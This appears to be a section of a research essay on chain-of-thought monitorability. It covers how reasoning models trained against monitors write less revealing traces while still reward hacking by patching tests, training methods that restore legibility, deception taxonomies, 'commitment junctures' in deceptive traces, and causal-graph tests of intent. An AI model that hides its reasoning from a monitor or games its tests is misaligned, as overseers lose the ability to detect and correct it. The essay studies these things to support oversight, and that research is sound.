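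A decline in monitorability doesn't by itself show concealment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Leaving the intention out lowers monitorability whether or not the model is trying to hide it.

OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle, published in November 2026, measures two factors that could contribute, one of which is how well a model reasons without a written trace. This ability improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token of real text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. draganover (2026) also argues, in the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*,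 that lowering perplexity reliably increases the work a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

The other measure is how well a model controls its trace. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. The March study had found that control fell by more than a factor of ten with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of training.

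These measures suggest different reasons why a trace might not mention a model's plan to misbehave. A model that reasons well without a trace may omit the plan because it doesn't need to write it down, which fits the internal-state model. A model with good control over its trace could be leaving the plan out to influence a reader, which fits the action model. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, and greater control shows only that a model could conceal its reasoning.

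OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flags depended on what the traces revealed, some of the difference could be because Astra's traces revealed less.

### Training that restores legibility

Developers can also train a model to write more informative traces. Anwar and colleagues do this without using a monitor. They sample several traces and outputs for the same prompt and reward a trace if it makes its own output easier to predict than the other traces do:

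reward = log P(output | prompt, its own trace) − log(average of P(output | prompt, trace) over all the sampled traces).

They divide this by the output's length.

Suppose a model writes ten programs, of which nine are real fixes and one is a patch. If the traces are honest, the patch has probability 1 after its own trace and 0 after the other nine, so its average probability is 0.1. Ignoring length, the patch's reward is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If all ten traces are interchangeable, the patch has probability 0.1 after each of them, and the reward is 0. Training concentrates on the least informative traces, so a model can't do well by improving traces that are already clear.

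A model would earn the same reward for writing its trace in a private code that shapes its output as for writing it in plain English. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues add a constraint that limits how much the outputs following a given trace can change, so that existing wording keeps roughly its old meaning. They applied the method, with and without the constraint, to the model that had learned to evade its monitor.

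| Model | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks flagged | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Retrained without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Retrained with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Retraining without the constraint nearly eliminated hacks, but more than two-thirds of the resulting programs were neither hacks nor correct. With the constraint, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Most of this drop came from the model hacking less often. If it had kept hacking at the old rate, about 54% of its programs would still have been undetected hacks, even with better detection.

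Anwar and colleagues call the two routes revelation, in which the model does the same thing but discloses it, and replacement, in which it does something else. Either would end the deception, but neither shows whether the model had been writing its earlier traces for the monitor. The same method worked on traces that had lost information through compression, where nobody had penalized the model for disclosing its reasoning. On GPQA, it recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length.

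*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes the opposite approach and puts a monitor's judgment into the reward. Researchers add material to a prompt that could push the model toward a target answer. One language model checks whether the answer matches the target, and a monitor checks whether the trace cites the added material as a reason and commits to the target. The reward penalizes disagreement between the two checks, whether the model reaches the target without disclosing the influence or claims the influence without reaching the target.

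Like the evasive trace, the resulting trace is an action aimed at a monitor, but now the model gains by being candid. The trace doesn't deceive the monitor if what it discloses is true. However, the reward depends only on the two judgments, so a model that would have given the target answer anyway also gains by citing the added material. The monitor might then believe that the material influenced the answer when it made no difference.

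### Concealed reasoning as strategic deception

*From Hallucination to Scheming* defines deception as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs. By that standard, obfuscated reasoning is deceptive if it regularly misleads a monitor, whatever caused the obfuscation. The paper's taxonomy separates behavioral deception, which is a side effect of training, from strategic deception, in which a system selects misleading outputs to advance an objective.

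Its example is a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, it may have learned that people reward agreement, or it may be trying to keep the user engaged by giving them a favorable view of the supplement. Only the last explanation makes the statement strategic.

The taxonomy classifies ordinary unfaithful reasoning as behavioral deception and the concealment of goal-directed reasoning as strategic deception. One reason to separate them is that they need different remedies. A developer can reduce behavioral deception by changing the training signal, but addressing strategic deception requires constraining the model's objectives and detecting when they diverge from the intended ones.

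The taxonomy classifies Baker and colleagues' result as strategic deception, which is open to objection. This category requires functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its outputs on that basis. Models that keep exploiting a reward while their traces become less revealing do seem to be pursuing an objective. But the same result could come from a habit that training reinforced, with no representation of the monitor's beliefs. The taxonomy treats most sycophancy as behavioral because training reinforces agreement, and training against a monitor reinforces innocent-looking traces in much the same way.

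A defender could reasonably reply that the taxonomy describes a spectrum and assigns each case to its best-supported explanation. The training setup then can't settle the classification alone, and neither can the success of a remedy. Anwar and colleagues' model improved when they changed the training signal, which points toward behavioral deception, but retraining might also have removed a strategy.

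The category also combines two kinds of concealment. In work by Krishna and colleagues (2025), a model's trace follows a hidden malicious directive while its output looks harmless, so a monitor that reads the trace could catch the model. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the trace itself had become misleading, so reading it no longer helped in the same way.

The taxonomy suggests how researchers could find evidence of intent. They can vary what a model gains by misleading someone. They can also examine its activations, since a strategic deceiver should represent the recipient's beliefs and the value of misleading that recipient. For the coding model, this would mean finding a representation of whether the monitor will notice the patch, then showing that changing the representation changes the wording of the trace. Few existing tests address this question. Of the 50 benchmarks the taxonomy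 surveys, 20 primarily study strategic deception, and only 8 concern deception of evaluators.

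## Whether there is a right choice among the three models

A single token in a reasoning trace can be an action, an observation and a step in a computation. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents with reinforcement learning, gives the usual token-level description, in which each token is an action and then becomes part of the state for the next token.

Suppose the coding model writes "test 3 expects 42" while preparing a patch. Its policy selected those tokens, it read them in later steps, and the patch depends on the 42. The wording may also be influenced by what a monitor would do with it. These descriptions can all be true at once, so an investigator has to ask which ones matter to a particular charge of deception.

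The table shows what each model of the trace implies when the coding model writes an ordinary trace about a patch and then reports to the user.

| Trace treated as | Decision | Reader | Who could be deceived | Verdict on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The trace | The monitor | The monitor | Deceptive if the model writes it to get a pass |
| Observation | The trace for the step that writes it, the report for the step that reads it | The model's answering step | The answering step | Deceptive only if the steps have different aims and the code is gone from the context |
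| Internal state | The report | The monitor, which reads a calculation not written for it | The user, through the report | Not deceptive |

The report is a decision in every row, so a false report could deceive the user whichever row is right.

### How much text makes one decision

Researchers also disagree about how much text belongs to one decision. *SeeUPO* contrasts the token-level description with a sequence-level one, in which each action is a whole sentence or turn. *RLiD* (2026) places the decision at the action that software carries out after reading the text. If the model receives input *x* and writes text *y*, and the software extracts the action *g*(*y*), the probability of an action *a* is

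π(*a* | *x*) = the sum of P(*y* | *x*) over every text *y* for which *g*(*y*) = *a*.

Suppose three traces, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, end in a patch, and a fourth, with probability 0.4, ends in a real fix. The model then chooses a patch with probability 0.6. *RLiD* shows that when the reward depends on the trace only through the action, giving credit to the action amounts to averaging the credit given to the tokens over all the traces that lead to that action, which removes noise from training.

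That condition fails if a monitor reads the trace and its verdict affects the reward. One of the three patching traces might be candid and the other two ordinary, and the monitor would then treat them differently even though the software submits the same patch. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) warns against merging the variables *X*, *Y* and *Z* into their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Merging every trace that ends in a patch likewise discards the difference between candor and concealment.

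Dividing the text too finely causes a different problem. Suppose the coding model has a patch and could say so in two places in its trace. The monitor flags the work only if both sentences are candid, and the model earns its extra point for a natural trace only if both are ordinary. The model writes two ordinary sentences and scores 2.

If we treat the first sentence as the decision and hold the second fixed, the monitor passes the work whatever the first sentence is. The model therefore can't intend the pass, and writing the first sentence isn't deceptive. The same holds for the second sentence. But if we treat both sentences as one decision, full candor scores 1, or 3 if a pass is guaranteed, so the model intends the pass.

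We can't avoid the choice by putting both the sentences and the whole trace in the same graph. Kenton and colleagues advise that variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. The full text of a trace determines each of its sentences, so a graph should contain either the sentences or the whole trace.

### Fitting a trace into a single decision

Ward and colleagues define intention only for graphs with one decision. They consider this enough to model supervised learning and the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process, and they leave graphs with several decisions to future work. A model that writes 5,000 tokens makes 5,000 choices in the token-level description, so anyone applying the definition has to reduce them to one. There are several ways to do this:

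- Treat one token or sentence as the decision and the rest as chance variables. This can miss an intention that only shows when sentences change together, as in the example above.
- Treat the whole trace as the decision. The answer then has to be part of the same decision or a fixed response to the trace.
- Treat the choice of policy as the decision. The policy is the rule that produces every token, so it covers the trace and the answer together.

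The last option is closest to Ward and colleagues' definition, which concerns the intention with which an agent chooses its policy. They point out that choosing a policy commits the agent to its future decisions. A person who plans on Monday to file false expense claims all week already intends to receive Friday's payment. For a reasoning model, the intention would belong to its rule for writing traces, not to any particular sentence.

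However, this option weakens the path theorem. Every trace comes from the policy, so a chain of arrows runs from the policy through the trace to the monitor, even if the trace is only scratch work. If the verdict affects the model's score, the investigator can no longer use the arrows to rule out an intention to get a pass, and has to compare scores instead. Kenton and colleagues also warn against drawing a policy as an ordinary variable instead of a mechanism, which they say caused confusion in earlier work.

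The comparison of scores depends on which other policies the agent could have followed. Ward and colleagues call these policies the reference set and let whoever applies the definition choose them. If the agent is a frozen model that could only have written ordinary traces, the set contains no honest policy, so the model can't intend the pass. If the agent includes the training process, which could have produced an honest model, an honest policy belongs in the set.

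### Where a trace becomes committed to deceiving

Experiments might show which part of a trace matters most. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, look for the sentence at which a model becomes committed to deceiving. They cut a trace off after a given sentence, let the model continue from there 50 times, and count how many continuations end in deception. Repeating this at different sentences shows how the probability of deception changes along the trace.

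They built five environments in which deception pays but no prompt asks for it:

- In Bluff, a player puts cards face down and claims that they are all of a certain rank.
- In Maze Guide, a guide who earns a fee for every instruction directs an explorer through a maze.
- In Investment Advisor, an advisor earns the highest commission on the product that is worst for the investor.
- In Car Sales, a seller answers questions about a car whose defects only the seller knows.
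- In Offer Negotiation, a job candidate can claim to have a better offer elsewhere.

The full state of each environment determines whether an act counts as deceptive. In Bluff, for instance, a claim is deceptive if any card doesn't match it. For each of four models, Merrill and Srivastava collected 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive traces per environment, or 100,000 in total.

They call a sentence a deceptive commitment juncture if it raises the probability of deception by more than 30 percentage points, and an honest one if it lowers it by as much. With 50 continuations, an estimated probability has a standard error of at most √(0.25/50), or about 0.07. The difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.10, so the threshold is roughly three standard errors.

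| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Average position in trace | Honest traces with an honest juncture | Average position in trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

For three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no deceptive juncture. The probability may have risen in smaller steps or been high from the start, and the search, which tested only about 15 points per trace, could also have missed some junctures. The share of deceptive traces with a juncture also depended heavily on the environment. It was 81.8% for Qwen-7B in Maze Guide and 2.0% for Qwen-14B in Offer Negotiation.

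When junctures did occur, people could usually recognize them. Merrill and Srivastava showed workers excerpts that ended just before or just after a juncture. The share of excerpts that a majority judged deceptive rose from 26.1% to 78.7% when the juncture was included.

Programs that looked only at vocabulary predicted junctures barely better than chance in an environment they hadn't trained on, scoring at most 0.544 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Programs that used the models' attention patterns scored between 0.641 and 0.729. The researchers also took a few attention heads, the network components that draw information from earlier tokens, and replaced their activity with activity from honest continuations. Changing between 0.8% and 8.3% of the heads made the deceptive sentence 45.5% to 75.4% less likely in Bluff, and 30.7% to 77.3% less likely in the other environments.

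### Whether a point of commitment is a decision

A juncture shows that a sentence changed what was likely to follow, but it isn't necessarily a decision in the formal sense, because a decision has to adapt to what it can achieve. Shkolnikov's program flips two coins, one to determine whether it trades on inside information and one to determine whether it admits doing so. The probability that the program trades without admitting it starts at 0.25, rises to 0.5 if the first coin selects trading, and then rises to 1 if the second selects denial. The second rise exceeds the threshold, so the second coin produces a deceptive juncture even though the program hasn't made a decision.

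A decision to deceive can also produce no juncture in the trace. The coding model that always writes an ordinary trace about a patch has a probability of deception of 1 from the first sentence to the last. Merrill and Srivastava's dataset would exclude this model, because they kept only situations in which the same model was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive.

They acknowledge that their labels are based on acts, not intent. Maze Guide labels any move off the shortest path as deceptive, so a guide that misreads the map counts as a deceiver. To find out whether a juncture reflects a decision, researchers could repeat the search with different incentives, for example by paying the guide a fixed fee for the whole route. If the junctures became rarer when misleading the explorer no longer earned the guide more, that would suggest the model had been writing those sentences for their effects.

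### Two accurate graphs and a wrong one

Kenton and colleagues show that two graphs with different numbers of agents can both accurately describe the same system. Their example is the actor-critic design, in which the actor chooses actions using the critic's predictions of reward. If the critic predicts 5 for one action and 3 for another, the actor takes the first and has a utility of 5. If the real reward is 4, the critic's utility is −(4 − 5)² = −1.

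A detailed graph of an actor-critic system has two agents, the actor and the critic, while a coarser graph with only some of the variables has one. Both are accurate. The coarser graph also shows that the system has an incentive to influence the state of the world and the reward.

A third graph looks reasonable but treats only the critic as an agent. The state and the reward don't lie on the path from the critic's prediction to its utility, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, when it is trying to do so through the actor. The mistake is to leave out an agent while keeping the variables through which it acts.

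We can draw a reasoning model trained against a monitor in similar ways. In a detailed graph, the trace and the answer are separate decisions, though they usually belong to one agent because they serve the same reward. In a coarser graph, the model's whole output is one decision. Both graphs have a path from the model's choice through the monitor's verdict to the model's score.

If we draw only the answer as a decision, that path disappears, and we would wrongly conclude that the model isn't trying to influence the monitor. We could also overlook a remedy that Sahbane and colleagues test, which removes the paths in a game that give an agent an incentive to deceive, because this graph contains no such path. But if the model's traces don't adapt to the monitor, the same graph is accurate.

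Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust an analysis based only on the paths in a graph of this kind when no mechanism except a decision's responds to another mechanism. Their example is a system that recommends content to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. An earlier graph suggested that the system had no incentive to change those opinions. But if its designers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and therefore what the system recommends. For a trace drawn as a chance variable, the condition requires that the process producing the trace not respond to the monitor's rule.

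The labels also depend on which variables we include in the graph. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that the finished thermometer reads correctly. The blueprint is the decision if the graph includes it; otherwise the thermometer is. Similarly, the choice of weights during training could be the decision in one graph, while the trace could be the decision in another that leaves training out. The two graphs are compatible, because the first describes how the trace depends on the weights and the second describes which traces the whole process produces.

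### Whether experiments can settle the question

Kenton and colleagues' work is the best support for the view that experiments determine which role a trace has. Once researchers have chosen the variables, they use the adaptation test to label each one, and others can check the predictions that follow from the labels.

One could reply, as the thermometer example suggests, that the experiment can begin only after someone has chosen the variables. But that choice is limited, because it must be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable. Two accurate graphs must also predict the same result for any experiment on the variables they share, as the detailed and coarse graphs of the actor-critic system do.

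Another view is that the purpose of the inquiry determines the roles. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) supports something close to this by arguing that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame made up of four commitments:

1. A boundary between the system and its surroundings.
2. The causal variables used to decide whether the system is the source of its actions.
3. A principle for deciding whether it is pursuing a goal.
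4. A choice of which changes in behavior count as adaptation.

A purpose can give us a reason to choose some of these commitments over others, although the paper calls them arbitrary. A developer who wants to correct a model's traces should probably draw the boundary to include the training process, because that is what the developer can change. A user deciding whether to trust the next answer is more interested in the finished model.

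*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then depend on someone's perspective rather than being an objective feature of the system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and restricts genuine agency to systems capable of the highest. However, a fact can depend on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 1 meter per second in a train moving at 30 meters per second moves at 1 relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track, and anyone can check both speeds.

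More practically, a developer could choose the frame that clears its own model of deception. For example, it could count only the frozen weights as the agent and then never tell the model about a change in the monitor. Investigators can reduce this risk by stating the frame before they run the experiment and by reporting whether another reasonable frame would change the verdict.

The trace may also have none of these roles, because the model may not be an agent. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes a system that uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and that it is unclear how far language models do this. Kenton and colleagues describe a system in which *X* causes *Y* and *Y* causes *Z*, with no decisions or utilities, and their procedure correctly finds no agents in it. If a prompt, a trace and an answer are linked in the same way, it makes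 no sense to ask whom the trace was meant to mislead.

But this argument would also imply that the model's answers aren't deceptive, even a lie that gets a user to install a patch. Shkolnikov's trading experiment gives some evidence against it, because the models' preference for concealment in their answers depended on what the recipient already knew. A model could still be an agent in its answers and not in its traces. The adaptation test can detect this, so whether a model is an agent in its traces is also partly an experimental question.

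It therefore seems that experiments can determine a trace's role once we have chosen the variables and the boundary of the system. The purpose of the inquiry is a reasonable guide to those choices.

### What a verdict of deception should state

Without those choices, "the model's reasoning was deceptive" is too vague for another laboratory to check. A verdict should state:

- which system it concerns, and whether that includes the training process or software that edits the context;
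- which variables the investigator used, and how much text counted as one decision;
- which definition of deception applies, who was deceived and about what;
- which other policies the system could have followed;
- what the investigator changed, how the system could learn of the change, and what difference in its behavior counted as a response.

In the test-patching example, the verdict could apply to a coding model with frozen weights and a prompt that describes the monitor. If the whole trace is treated as the decision and honesty as the alternative, then under Sahbane and colleagues' definition the model deceives the monitor in the one run in ten that produces a patch. The deception is about whether the code is a real fix. The evidence would be that the model disclosed its patches when the prompt guaranteed a pass.

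Another laboratory could repeat the experiment with a differently worded guarantee. If the traces stayed ordinary, the first result may have come from the wording, and the charge of deception would lose its main support even though the monitor still passed the patches.
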